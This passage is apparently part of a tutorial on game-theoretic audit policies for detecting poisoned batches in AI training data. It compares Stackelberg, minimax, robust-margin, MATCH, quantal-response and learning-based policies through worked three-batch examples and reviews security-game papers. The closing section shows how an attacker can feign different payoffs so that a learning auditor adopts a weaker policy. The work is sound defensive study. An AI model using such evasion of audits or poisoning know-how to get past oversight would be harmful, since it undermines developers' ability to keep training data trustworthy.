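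The minimax policy avoids the problem because it is computed from the harms alone, without the attacker's gains. It checks batch 1 with probability 0.25 and batch 2 with probability 0.75, which makes the expected harm 3 on each of the three batches. No one-batch attacker can cause more expected harm than that, whatever it wants or believes. This policy was the same as the Stackelberg policy in the zero-sum version of the example. Here they differ, so the auditor has to choose between an expected harm of 1.5 that depends on a tie-break and a cap of 3 that holds however ties are broken.

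### A loss that more observation does not cure

Blum and colleagues include a game of this type to show that their theorem on zero-sum games does not extend to others. The defender can check one target per round, and only two targets matter. The attacker gets 1 from either of them if it is unchecked and 0 if it is checked. The defender's payoffs differ:

| | Defender's payoff if checked | Defender's payoff if unchecked |
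|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Target 2 | 0 | −1 |

The Stackelberg policy checks each target half the time, which leaves the attacker indifferent between them. The defender's expected payoff is 0.5 if the attacker chooses target 1 and −0.5 if it chooses target 2. An attacker that has seen an odd number of rounds k cannot have seen both targets checked equally often, so it attacks the one it saw checked less. Each target is equally likely to be that one, so the defender's average payoff is 0 for every odd k.

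A slight shift in the policy fixes this. If the defender checks target 1 with probability 0.5 − ε and target 2 with probability 0.5 + ε, an attacker with enough observations notices that target 1 is less protected and almost always attacks it, so the defender earns nearly 0.5. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the Stackelberg policy forgoes almost 0.5 however long the attacker watches. The printed example shifts the policy the other way, checking target 1 with probability 0.5 + ε. That must be a slip, because the attacker would then choose target 2 and the defender would earn about −0.5. Muthukumar and Sahai restate the game with the correct probabilities.

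The gain from tailoring the policy to k observations grows with k in this game, whereas it shrinks in zero-sum games. At k = 1, the best policy checks target 1 a quarter of the time and earns only 1/8, because an attacker who sees only one observation often fails to detect the tilt. The gain approaches 1/2 only when k is large.

Muthukumar and Sahai prove that this is usual. Their theorem covers games in which the leader has two actions, the Stackelberg policy mixes them, and the leader's payoff drops suddenly when the follower switches to its other best response. In every such game, the leader's average payoff stays below the Stackelberg payoff even as the number of observations goes to infinity, and the limiting shortfall is at least half the drop. In the three-batch example, the auditor in effect chooses between checking batch 1 and batch 2, and the harm jumps by 6 at the tie. Half of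 that jump is 3, which matches the rise from 1.5 to 4.5.

The proof uses the central limit theorem. A sample average falls on the wrong side of its true value about half the time, however large the sample. A follower may also be so badly misled that it picks an option far from the tie, which can help the leader, but the probability of this falls exponentially as the sample grows. In one example with both effects, the Stackelberg payoff is 0.5, and the leader averages 0.75 when the follower has a single observation. The leader's average is below 0.5 from eight observations onwards and approaches 0.25 in the limit.

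### How large a safety margin needs to be

The tilt in the two-target game is a safety margin, and its size depends on how large the attacker's errors may be. In the earlier coin-toss game, the margin of 0.02 is enough for a follower who knows the policy exactly. A follower who estimates the policy from observed rounds needs about 23,000 observations before Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a wrong answer less than 1% of the time.

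In the three-batch example, the auditor can get a larger margin with a moderate increase in the promised harm, from 1.5 to 1.75. To make the attacker prefer batch 1 by a margin of 1, the auditor solves 10 × (1 − p₁) = 6 × (1 − p₂) + 1 and gets p = (0.5625, 0.4375, 0). The attacker then expects 4.375 from batch 1, 3.375 from batch 2 and 3 from batch 3.

An attacker who estimates p₁ from observed frequencies switches to batch 2 only if its estimate exceeds 0.625, which is 0.0625 above the true value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this after k draws is at most e^(−2 × 0.0625² × k), which falls below 1% at k = 590. This bound is somewhat loose, and a normal approximation gives about 340 draws. For an annotator who sees one draw a week, 590 draws take more than eleven years and 340 take about six and a half.

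The table compares the three policies. The 26-round column represents half a year of weekly draws, all of which the attacker has seen.

| Audit policy | Promised harm (strong attacker) | Blind attacker | Attacker saw 26 rounds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg (0.625, 0.375, 0) | 1.5 | 4 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Safety margin of 1 (0.5625, 0.4375, 0) | 1.75 | 3.83 | 2.9 | 6.75 |
| Minimax on harms (0.25, 0.75, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

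After 26 rounds, the attacker still picks the wrong batch about 23% of the time under the policy with a margin of 1. The auditor is then hardly better off than with the minimax policy, and it has accepted a worst case of 6.75.

A margin of g, for g up to 2, increases the promised harm by g/4, and the probability of a wrong choice is at most e^(−kg²/128). Four times as many observations therefore allow a margin half as wide for the same bound. Muthukumar and Sahai prove a general result of this kind. Each follower response is the best response to some region of policies, and the Stackelberg policy normally lies at a corner of one such region, so small errors in what the follower sees can change its response. Their "robust commitment" moves the policy into the interior by a short distance that shrinks as the number of observations N grows.

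If m is the number of dimensions in the leader's policy (roughly the number of batches), the loss compared with the Stackelberg payoff is of order

(m/N)^p + e^(−c × N^(1 − 2p)),

for any p below 1/2, where c is a constant that depends on the game. The first term is the cost of moving away from the corner. The second is the chance that the follower's estimate crosses the edge anyway. Sampling errors are themselves of order 1/√N, so a policy that approached the corner as fast as that would never make crossings rare. This is why p has to stay below 1/2.

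To find a safe distance, the proof places an ellipsoid around the new policy that is guaranteed to lie within the constraints that meet at the corner. The ellipsoid comes from interior-point methods for linear programming. The proof then bounds the probability that the observed frequencies fall outside the ellipsoid. The calculation takes almost no time once the auditor has the Stackelberg policy.

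The result requires the region to have an interior, so that there is room to move. It also requires that the auditor know the attacker's payoffs and that the number of observations exceed a multiple of m. That multiple can be large if the corner is sharp or if other edges of the region are close by. With hundreds of batches and one draw a week, collecting enough observations would take longer than an annotator's working life.

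Conversely, Muthukumar and Sahai prove that no policy can earn more than the Stackelberg payoff plus C × n × √(m/N), where n is the number of options the follower has and C depends on the game. A leader can try to beat the Stackelberg payoff by sitting close to an edge and misleading the follower into the neighbouring response. At the edge itself, the follower is indifferent between the two responses, and neither earns the leader more than the Stackelberg payoff. Any extra gain must come from the distance to the edge, and the follower rarely misjudges the policy by much more than 1/√N. With many observations, the robust commitment is therefore close to the best policy of any kind.

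The experiments tested the construction on random security games with five targets, with rewards between 0 and 1 and penalties between −1 and 0. The Stackelberg policy did badly on average. The robust commitments did much better, even when the attacker had seen many rounds, and their distance from the ideal payoff shrank at about the rate 1/√N. In two games small enough for a brute-force search to find the best policy for each N, the robust commitments came closer to it than the theory predicted. The simulated attackers relied strictly on observed frequencies and made no other errors.

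In these games, both sides benefit when the attacker estimates the policy accurately, which Muthukumar and Sahai call surprising for opponents. In a zero-sum game, an auditor has no reason to help annotators estimate its audit rates. But an auditor who relies on a safety margin may do better to publish the rates and keep only the draws secret, because sampling error can't lead an attacker who knows the rates to target the medical questions by mistake. This works only if annotators believe the published rates. Muthukumar and Sahai assume that the follower trusts the leader to keep drawing from one fixed policy, and they leave the question of how to build that trust to later work.

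### Attackers who take any nearly best option

An attacker may choose badly not only because of sampling error, but also because it misjudges what a batch is worth or stops looking once it finds something good enough. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, cover all these cases without specifying the cause. They assume that the follower considers every option whose expected payoff is less than δ below that of its best option, and takes the one that is worst for the leader. A δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium gives the leader the highest payoff under this assumption.

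In the three-batch example with δ = 1, the robust policy has a safety margin of 1. Batch 2 is exactly 1 behind batch 1, just enough to rule batch 2 out, and the harm is 1.75. Against the same attacker, the harm is 7.5 under the Stackelberg policy and 3 under the minimax policy. Gan and colleagues prove that such differences can be large in general. They construct a game with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1 in which the Stackelberg and minimax policies both yield payoffs at least 1/4 lower than the robust policy does.

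The definition has to say "less than δ" because some games would have no best policy if the follower could also take options exactly δ worse than its best one. In one example in the paper, the leader earns 1 − ξ by playing a certain action with a tiny probability ξ. The leader earns more as ξ shrinks, but at ξ = 0 the follower can choose a response that leaves the leader with nothing. COBRA, the algorithm from the experiments with pirates and treasure, has this flaw in its precaution against nearly best choices. Gan and colleagues prove that, with the strict inequality, an equilibrium exists in every game for every δ above 0.

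They also bound how much payoff the leader loses by using the robust policy. The bound depends on what they call the game's inducibility gap, Δ. This is the largest number such that, for every option the follower has, some policy makes that option better for the follower than all others by at least Δ. If δ is smaller than Δ, the robust policy's payoff is at least the Stackelberg payoff minus δ/Δ.

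The proof mixes two policies. Under the Stackelberg policy, the follower's intended option is at least as good for the follower as any other. The second policy, chosen without regard to the leader's payoff, makes that option better than any other by Δ. If the leader puts weight δ/Δ on the second policy and the rest on the Stackelberg policy, the intended option is better by at least δ, and the leader keeps at least a fraction 1 − δ/Δ of the Stackelberg payoff.

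The theorem does not apply directly to the three batches, because making batch 3 the attacker's best choice would take 1.2 audits and the auditor has only one. But the proof needs only a policy that makes batch 1 clearly the best choice. Under the policy (0, 2/3, 1/3), the attacker expects 10 from batch 1 and 2 from each of the others, a margin of 8. Mixing one part of this policy with seven parts of the Stackelberg policy gives a margin of 1 and a harm of 1.81, slightly worse than the 1.75 the auditor gets by solving for the margin directly.

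As δ falls to zero, the robust payoff rises to the Stackelberg payoff, provided Δ is positive. The payoff changes smoothly while δ is below Δ but can drop suddenly once δ exceeds it. For very large δ, the attacker might do anything, and the robust policy becomes the minimax policy on harms. A larger δ therefore means the auditor trusts the attacker less to know its own interest.

Gan and colleagues prove that finding a robust policy whose payoff is within 1/(2n) of the best is NP-hard, where n is the number of options the follower has, so no fast method works for all games unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The problem is hard because the leader has to decide which near-best options to tolerate, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with n. They also give an algorithm that gets within any fixed distance of the optimum in a time that grows faster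 than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. When δ is below Δ, the mixing argument gives a fast approximation.

The hardness proof uses general games, and Gan and colleagues leave security games to future work. An auditor can avoid the difficulty by settling for a plain safety margin. For each batch, it solves a linear program to find the best policy that makes that batch the attacker's favourite by at least δ, and then it keeps the best of these policies. This takes only one linear program per batch, but it may miss a better policy that leaves the attacker other options that are nearly as good for the attacker and do the auditor no harm.

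### Unknown payoffs

A safety margin also protects an auditor who has misjudged the attacker's gains. Suppose the auditor assumes batch 2 is worth 6 to the attacker, but it is really worth more. Under the Stackelberg policy, the attacker switches to batch 2 even if the difference is tiny. With a margin of 1, the attacker stays with batch 1 unless batch 2 is worth more than about 7.8.

Gan and colleagues show how to choose the margin when the leader has to learn the payoffs. The leader samples noisy payoffs for both sides, for every combination of actions, until each estimate is within ε of the truth. It then computes the robust policy for a margin of δ + 2ε instead of δ. With high probability, this policy earns at least the robust payoff for δ + 4ε, minus 2ε. The number of samples needed grows as 1/ε², and no method can do much better. If δ is larger than Δ, there are games in which every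 method risks losing half the payoff range, however many samples it takes.

Most auditors of training data could not collect the number of samples required. With three possible checks, three possible attacks, an accuracy of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula in the proof requires about 1,180 samples for each of the nine combinations, or about 10,600 in all. Taking one sample of the auditor's harm could mean corrupting a batch, training a model on it and measuring the change in behaviour. Sampling the attacker's gain is harder because the auditor doesn't know what the attacker wants. Gan and colleagues say that how to learn without access to the follower's payoffs is an open problem.

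### Limiting the auditor's loss by the attacker's error

A fixed margin offers no protection beyond its limit. Under the policy with a margin of 1, an attacker whose mistake costs it exactly 1 raises the harm from 1.75 to 6.75. The MATCH algorithm removes this cliff. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012), designed it so that small mistakes by the attacker can cost the defender only a little. For every target the attacker might choose by mistake, the algorithm requires that

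defender's extra loss ≤ β × attacker's loss from the mistake.

Under this constraint, it finds the policy with the best payoff against an attacker who makes no mistakes. With β = 1, the defender never loses more from an attacker's mistake than the attacker does.

In the three-batch example, β = 1 gives the policy (0.4375, 0.5625, 0), with a promised harm of 2.25. If the attacker picks batch 2, it gives up 3 and the harm also rises by 3, to 5.25. Against an attacker who has seen 26 rounds, the expected harm is about 2.3, less than under any of the three policies in the table above. The policy also tolerates a larger error in the estimate of the attacker's gains, since the attacker would not prefer batch 2 unless its value to the attacker reached almost 12.9.

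Changing β moves the policy between the two extremes. At β = 0, the auditor accepts no extra loss from any mistake, which gives the minimax policy on harms. At β = 5, the policy is the one with a safety margin of 1. As β grows further, the policy approaches the Stackelberg policy. Pita and colleagues argue that these two limits hold in security games generally. They offer no method for choosing β and use β = 1 in all their experiments.

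The experiments compared MATCH with BRQR, an algorithm that uses a probabilistic model of human error. On the crowd-work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, 363 participants played 8,823 games in which three guards protected eight gates. Participants saw both sides' payoffs and the exact probability that a guard would be at each gate, so any errors came from how they chose, not from limited observation. They could earn 15 cents per point. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the obvious choice in two test games.

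Pita and colleagues chose 100 of the 104 payoff tables from a set of 1,000 random ones, in which the two sides' payoffs ranged from strongly opposed to unrelated. They chose them so that the two algorithms' policies ranged from nearly identical to very different. MATCH did as well as BRQR or better in over 90% of the 104 settings. That figure includes draws, and some draws were likely because the policies were sometimes so similar. It is still a good result for an algorithm whose single parameter nobody had tuned. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) treats robust methods such as MATCH and models of attacker behaviour as competing approaches to the same problem.

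MATCH is attractive to an auditor of training data because it requires no theory of why annotators make mistakes. However, the auditor must know the attacker's gains, because MATCH measures every mistake by how much the attacker loses by it. Choosing β = 1 also assumes that the two sides' payoffs are on a common scale. Both sides counted points in the pirate games, but there is no natural way to compare the value of an annotator's bribe with the harm from a model's bad medical advice.

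### When planning for the strong attacker is cautious

The conservative principle of Kim and colleagues holds for the minimax policy on harms in any game with one attacked batch, zero-sum or not.

The guarantee can fail for the Stackelberg policy. In the example, every weaker attacker considered here does more harm than the promised 1.5. The strong attacker therefore does less harm than any of them, provided it breaks ties in the auditor's favour.

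By the theorem of Korzhyk and colleagues, the Stackelberg policy in the example is still an equilibrium policy when the attacker cannot see it, so the auditor can keep (0.625, 0.375, 0). But the theorem does not guarantee that the auditor still gets the Stackelberg payoff. In this equilibrium the attacker corrupts batch 1 three quarters of the time and batch 2 the rest, and the expected harm is 3, twice the Stackelberg value.

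Whether the minimax policy is worth using depends mostly on what the auditor knows about the attacker. Computing it requires only the auditor's own harms, which are already difficult to estimate. Computing any policy whose predicted harm is below 3 in the example also requires the attacker's gains, and an auditor who suspects poisoning but doesn't know its purpose has little basis for estimating those. An auditor who uses a Stackelberg policy can at least calculate the expected harm on every batch, including those it expects the attacker to leave alone. In the example, the results are 1.5, 7.5 and 3, and the 7.5 is a clear sign that the policy depends on a tie.

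## An attacker who usually, but not always, picks the better option

A safety margin covers mistakes up to a fixed size, and MATCH limits how much each mistake can cost the auditor. Neither uses an estimate of how often an attacker makes which mistake. Quantal response, a model from economics, supplies one. If Uᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff from corrupting batch i, the attacker picks that batch with probability

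qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / (exp(λU₁) + … + exp(λUₙ)).

The nonnegative parameter λ measures how strongly payoffs influence the attacker's choice. At λ = 0, the attacker picks every batch with the same probability. As λ grows, the probability concentrates on the best batch, so the limit is a strong attacker, except that it splits ties evenly instead of favouring the auditor. In between, each extra unit of payoff multiplies a batch's odds by e^λ, about 2.7 at λ = 1, so the attacker makes large mistakes less often than small ones. The value of λ depends on the payoff units, so an auditor who switches from dollars to cents has to divide λ by 100.

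In the zero-sum version of the three-batch example (harms of 10, 6 and 3), the minimax policy gives the attacker an expected payoff of 3.75 on each of the first two batches and 3 on the third. At λ = 1, the attacker picks each of the first two with probability 0.40 and the third with probability 0.19, so the expected harm is 3.61. The table compares this policy with two others.

| Attacker | Minimax policy | Always audit batch 1 | Best policy for this λ |
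|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (blind) | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| λ = 0.1 | 3.51 | 3.59 | 3.40 |
| λ = 1 | 3.61 | 5.84 | 3.59 |
| λ → ∞ (strong) | 3.75 | 6.00 | 3.75 |

Always auditing batch 1 is the best policy against a blind attacker, but at λ = 0.1 it is already worse than the minimax policy. At λ = 1, an auditor who knows λ exactly can save only 0.02.

Knowing λ helps more when the two sides have different stakes. In the version where the medical batch does harm of 12 but the attacker gains only 6 from it, the Stackelberg policy limits harm to 1.5 if the attacker breaks a tie in the auditor's favor. A quantal-response attacker splits its choices between the tied options, so the harm is 4.2 at λ = 1 and 4.5 in the limit. The best policy for λ = 1 is about (0.45, 0.55, 0), with a harm of 2.43, compared with 3 for the minimax policy on harms. MATCH with β = 1 gives nearly the same policy, (0.4375,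 0.5625, 0), and the same harm, without any estimate of λ. If the attacker chooses blindly, both policies allow a harm of about 3.5, so the minimax policy would have been better.

### Computing the policy

The best policy for a given λ is hard to find directly because the auditor's expected payoff is a ratio of two sums of exponentials, and a search that climbs towards better policies can get stuck on a local peak. Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, instead use a binary search on the payoff. If the payoff is N/D, with D always positive, then some policy achieves at least r exactly when the minimum of rD − N over all policies is zero or less. The algorithm tests the value of r halfway between a known lower and upper limit, discards the half of the range that cannot contain the best payoff, and repeats. With payoffs between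 −10 and 10, 11 tests locate the best payoff to within 0.01.

Each guess still requires minimising rD − N. The first algorithm, GOSAQ, replaces every coverage probability with an exponential function of itself. This makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is also the global one and a solver can find it quickly. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's payoff is within ε of the best possible, where ε is the precision at which the guessing stops.

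That proof assumes that the auditor can assign any check to any target. Air marshals break this assumption because their flights have to connect, and an auditing team would break it if its only doctor had to check all the medical batches. For such cases, the second algorithm, PASAQ, replaces each exponential curve with K straight segments and solves a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its payoff falls short of the best by at most

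2C₁/K + (C₂ + 1)ε,

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the payoffs and λ.

The error vanishes as K grows and ε shrinks, but the constants in the formula are enormous. In the zero-sum three-batch example with λ = 1, C₁ is about 2.7 billion, so with 20 segments the theorem allows an error of more than 250 million in a game where the harm cannot exceed 10. PASAQ does far better in practice. Yang and colleagues found that on random games its policies were almost as good as GOSAQ's once it used more than 10 segments. With 200 targets and 12,000 permitted assignments, it took less than four minutes. The US Coast Guard used it to plan patrols in the port of Boston. An auditor whose reviewers can check any batch can use GOSAQ instead, which has a much tighter guarantee.

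Both algorithms take λ as given, and both assume that the attacker compares expected payoffs. Experiments with people cast doubt on the second assumption.

### How people chose targets

In the experiments from the previous section, MATCH usually did as well as or better than BRQR, the earlier algorithm that plans for quantal response. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the fault lay in the expected payoffs and not in the idea of random choice. Their model, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), keeps the exponential formula but replaces λUᵢ with a weighted sum:

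w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty.

A SUQR player adds up the displayed coverage, reward and penalty, giving each a fixed weight, rather than multiplying rewards and penalties by their probabilities to compute an expected payoff. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from 33 people who had played ten of the earlier games and got −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. With these weights, adding ten percentage points of coverage deters a player as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points.

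They then tested the predictions on 100 other payoff tables. Ordinary quantal response with λ = 0.76 gave a distribution of choices that was statistically compatible with the real one in 8% of the tables. Even the best model, SUQR, was compatible in only 51%. Adding two weights to SUQR, for the defender's reward and penalty, lowered this to 44%.

The weights describe people who avoid heavily guarded targets more than expected payoffs justify. Applied to the zero-sum three-batch example under the minimax policy, they predict that 91% of attackers would corrupt batch 3, which is never audited but offers only 3 instead of 3.75, and that the expected harm would be 3.07. This extrapolates from players who chose among eight gates and faced penalties for getting caught, but it shows how far a person may depart from ordinary quantal response without choosing at random.

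Nguyen and colleagues compared MATCH with the policy computed from SUQR in the same game of guards and gates. Most participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who were paid one dollar plus a bonus based on their results. The researchers also recruited 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. Altogether, 547 people played 11,102 games. Each row of the table covers 22 payoff tables, and a win means a statistically significant difference in the defender's average payoff.

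| Players and game | SUQR policy won | No significant difference | MATCH won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Mechanical Turk workers, 24 gates, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Mechanical Turk workers, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The old weights came from the eight-gate games with Mechanical Turk workers. They still worked against experts and in a larger game, but less well. Re-estimating them from 388 choices in the larger game restored most of the lead. The researchers had picked payoff tables on which the competing algorithms gave clearly different policies, so the differences between the algorithms would probably be smaller in typical games.

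Some of SUQR's advantage came from its model of how people weigh risk, which MATCH can also use. When Nguyen and colleagues put the same weighted sum into MATCH and tuned β, MATCH's record against the SUQR policy improved from 1 win and 13 losses to 3 wins and 5 losses. An auditor with good data on how annotators weigh risks could therefore use either method. Without such data, the case for SUQR is weaker, although its borrowed weights remained effective against the experts.

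The experts also provide the most direct test of the strong attacker. Against them, the SUQR policy earned more than the Stackelberg policy in all 22 payoff tables, and significantly more in 19. The experts did choose somewhat better than the other players, with a λ of 0.91 under ordinary quantal response, compared with 0.77 for the Mechanical Turk workers. But a λ of 0.91 is still far from perfect play, since it makes an option worth one point more only about two and a half times as likely to be chosen.

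These experiments resemble data work only in that researchers and companies also hire annotators on Mechanical Turk. The players knew every probability and payoff. They had to attack something, and a failed attack cost them a few cents. An annotator sees none of these numbers, can choose to work honestly, and may lose their account if caught. The players were also all human, so the fitted weights are weak evidence about an attacker who has a language model choose which batches to corrupt.

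### A guarantee without a fitted model

An auditor without data on attackers' behavior might prefer a policy that works for every reasonable version of quantal response. In *Monotonic Maximin*, Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues assume only that the attacker is at least as likely to choose an option with a higher expected payoff as one with a lower payoff, and equally likely to choose options with equal payoffs. This assumption covers the exponential formula for every λ, mixtures of attackers with different values of λ, and an attacker who chooses uniformly at random. The monotonic maximin policy gives the defender the highest guaranteed payoff against all such attackers.

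Checking n attackers is enough to find a given policy's guarantee, where n is the number of options. The worst attacker allowed by the assumption always picks with equal probability among the K options with the highest expected payoff to it, for some K between 1 and n. At K = 1 it is a strong attacker, and at K = n it chooses blindly. Searching over all policies is harder because the attacker's ranking of the options changes with the policy. The exact method took more than seven minutes with ten targets. A faster version assumes only that the attacker is at least as likely to pick its best option as any other. It solves one linear program per target and handled 70 targets in under two seconds, but it guards against more attackers than necessary.

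In zero-sum games, monotonic maximin is the same as the minimax policy. In the three-batch example with different stakes, it is also the same as the minimax policy on harms. To keep harm below 3, the auditor must check batch 1 with probability above 0.25 against a strong attacker who prefers that batch, but below 0.25 against a blind attacker, whose harm is averaged. No policy satisfies both conditions, so the best guarantee is still 3.

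The method can improve on minimax in other games. Jiang and colleagues give an example with three targets, one check and payoffs between −10 and 10. In the next table, the first two columns of figures follow from their payoffs, and the last column uses the SUQR weights from the experiments with people in the same game. All figures are the defender's payoffs, so higher is better.

| Policy | Worst monotonic attacker | Worst attacker of any kind | Attacker with SUQR weights |
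|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic maximin (0.37, 0.53, 0.10) | −3.65 | −8.81 | −6.15 |
| Minimax on harms (0.33, 0.20, 0.47) | −4.38 | −4.38 | −4.38 |
| Stackelberg (0.15, 0.64, 0.21) | −3.80 | −7.47 | −6.05 |

The guarantee of −3.65 depends on targets 2 and 3 being worth the same to the attacker under the monotonic maximin policy, because the attacker must then, by assumption, choose them equally often. The defender gains 1.50 on average if the attacker goes for target 2 and loses 8.81 if it goes for target 3. An attacker who prefers target 3 because it is rarely guarded violates the assumption. The SUQR weights describe such an attacker and predict that it would choose target 3 about 73% of the time. The minimax policy on harms would then do best of the three policies, although it ignores the attacker's payoffs.

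In simulations with six targets, three checks and unrelated payoffs for the two sides, Jiang and colleagues found that monotonic maximin had an average payoff of 0.37 against the worst monotonic attacker, compared with 0.007 for MATCH, 0.029 for the Stackelberg policy and 0.099 for the policy for ordinary quantal response. Monotonic maximin is by definition the best policy against this attacker, so the size of its lead is more informative than the ranking. The gap between the other policies' predicted and actual payoffs is also informative. In games with 12 targets, the quantal-response policy had a predicted payoff of 0.67 and an actual payoff of 0.05, while the Stackelberg policy had a predicted payoff of 4.09 and an actual payoff of −0.05. Monotonic maximin kept its lead when the researchers added small errors to the attacker's payoffs, but lost most of it when the errors were larger.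 They did not test the policy on people.

### Learning from past attacks

An auditor could also try to learn how attackers choose by recording which batches they corrupt. This is easier when the choice is partly random. If a strong attacker always corrupts batch 1, the auditor learns only that no other batch is worth more to it. An attacker who follows quantal response sometimes corrupts the other batches too, and the auditor can estimate from the frequencies how much less they are worth. In the zero-sum example at λ = 1, the attacker corrupts batch 1 about 2.12 times as often as batch 3. The natural logarithm of 2.12 is about 0.75, which is the difference between the attacker's payoffs from the two batches, 3.75 and 3.

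*Three Strategies to Success* (Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues, 2016) proves that an auditor can learn the attacker's whole payoff function by watching it respond to three different policies. The proof assumes that the payoff from each batch is a linear function of its coverage, with an unknown slope and an unknown starting value. With n batches there are 2n unknowns, but adding the same amount to all payoffs doesn't change the attacker's behavior, so 2n − 1 remain. The attack frequencies under one policy give n − 1 equations, each comparing one of the other batches with the last batch. Two policies give 2n − 2 equations, one too few, and a third policy gives more than enough.

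Real frequencies are only estimates, so the auditor has to record many attacks under each policy. The number needed grows as

(1/ρ) × (1/(ενμ))² × log(n/δ).

Here ε is the permitted error in the payoffs, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and ρ is the smallest probability with which the attacker picks any batch. The other two quantities, ν and μ, measure how different the policies are. The first is the smallest difference in any batch's coverage between two of the policies, and the second falls to zero if one policy is a mixture of the other two. If ε is at most 1/4 and the estimated payoffs are within ε of the true ones, the policy computed from them gives the auditor a payoff at most 8ε below that of the best policy, on a scale from −1 to 1.

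As with PASAQ, the constants in the proof are far too pessimistic to use. With eight batches that each attract at least 5% of attacks, and policies that differ by the average amount in the paper's simulations, the proof requires nearly 200 billion attacks per policy to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. In the simulations, slightly more than 2,000 attacks per policy were enough to predict every batch's attack probability to within about 0.02. Learning was much slower when the three policies were chosen at random, which made them less different from each other. In data from human players, the three most different policies also gave better predictions than the three most similar ones in 19 of 22 payoff tables from one dataset and 7 of 8 from another.

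Haghtalab and colleagues had wildlife protection in mind, where rangers in some areas find more than a thousand snares a year. Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe warn in *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games* that data may be scarce even there. An auditor of preference data would need about 6,000 confirmed cases of poisoning by attackers who behave alike, and a developer with that many cases would need to address more urgent problems before fine-tuning its audit probabilities.

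The auditor also sees only the corruption that its checks uncover. If it checks a batch with probability 0.1, it finds about a tenth of the attacks there and can correct for this by multiplying by ten. But no correction works for a batch it never checks. The minimax policy in the three-batch example never checks batch 3, so the auditor would have to use some audits on batch 3, which is not otherwise worth checking, to find out how often attackers choose it. Policies that only shift effort between batches 1 and 2 don't meet the theorem's conditions either, because batch 3 always has the same coverage.

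An auditor with old data can fit a model of the attacker to the policies it has already used. Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2016), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, analyse this approach and give guarantees on the payoff when the defender plans with the learned model. But according to Haghtalab and colleagues, such a model is reliable only for policies similar to those in the data. If the auditor has never tried a nearly optimal policy, the model may not help it find one.

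Learning is possible with a strong attacker too. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) gives a method whose number of trial policies grows only polynomially with the size of the game. However, the defender may have to try some very bad policies to find out where the attacker switches from one option to another. With a quantal-response attacker, the defender can avoid this, because it can learn from any three sufficiently different policies, including three that already look good.

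All these methods assume that the attacker's payoffs stay the same. *Commitment Without Regrets*, by Balcan, Blum and colleagues, allows a different attacker in every round, even in the worst possible order, provided that each comes from a known list of k types. These attackers know the policy and best-respond to it. The guarantee limits the auditor's regret, which is how much more the best single policy in hindsight would have earned over T rounds than the auditor did. If the auditor learns each attacker's type after the attack, regret grows at most as √(T n² k log(nk)). If it learns only which batch the attacker chose, regret grows at most as T^(2/3) × n × k × (log(nk))^(1/3). Both bounds grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

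The proof divides the space of audit policies into regions in which every type has a fixed best response. Within a region, the auditor's payoff is a linear function of the policy, so some corner of the region is at least as good as any point inside. The auditor therefore needs to consider only a finite list of corners, and a standard learning algorithm can shift weight towards those that have done well. When the auditor sees only the attacked batch, it sets aside a few random rounds to estimate how common each type is.

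Average regret can take a long time to approach zero. With three batches, two types, payoffs between −1 and 1, and the unstated constant in each bound set to 1, it falls to 0.1 after about 3,200 rounds if the auditor learns the types and about 390,000 if it does not. At one round a week, that is 62 years and more than 7,000 years. The auditor also needs the list of types. Balcan and colleagues prove that if attackers can be of any type, in some games every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T. An auditor who knows nothing about who might poison its data therefore can't count on learning to do as well as the best fixed policy.

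### An attacker who feigns a weakness

Once the auditor adapts its policy to what attackers do, an attacker has a reason to mislead it. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who misleads the defender by acting as though its payoffs were different. In one example, a single guard protects two targets that matter equally to the defender. The attacker values target A at 3 and target B at 1. A defender who knows this guards A with probability 3/4, and the attacker expects a payoff of 3/4 from attacking A. If the attacker acts as though A were worth only 1, the defender learns to guard both targets equally. The attacker then expects 1.5 from attacking A, and the defender's expected loss rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

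The same trick works in the three-batch example with different stakes. If the auditor knows that the attacker's gains are 10, 6 and 3, it uses the Stackelberg policy, and the attacker's expected gain is 3.75. If the attacker instead behaves as if its gains were 4, 12 and 3, the same as the auditor's harms, the auditor concludes that the game is zero-sum and adopts the minimax policy on harms, (0.25, 0.75, 0). The attacker keeps corrupting batch 1, which is consistent with its pretended gains because all three batches are equally good under them. Its real expected gain is 7.5, twice what it would get by acting honestly, and the harm rises from 1.5 to 3.

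Gan and colleagues prove that this holds in general. An attacker always does best by misleading the defender into playing the minimax policy on harms, which the defender could have computed without learning anything about the attacker. Learning therefore doesn't help against an attacker who keeps up the best lie, but such an attacker does no more harm than the minimax policy allows.

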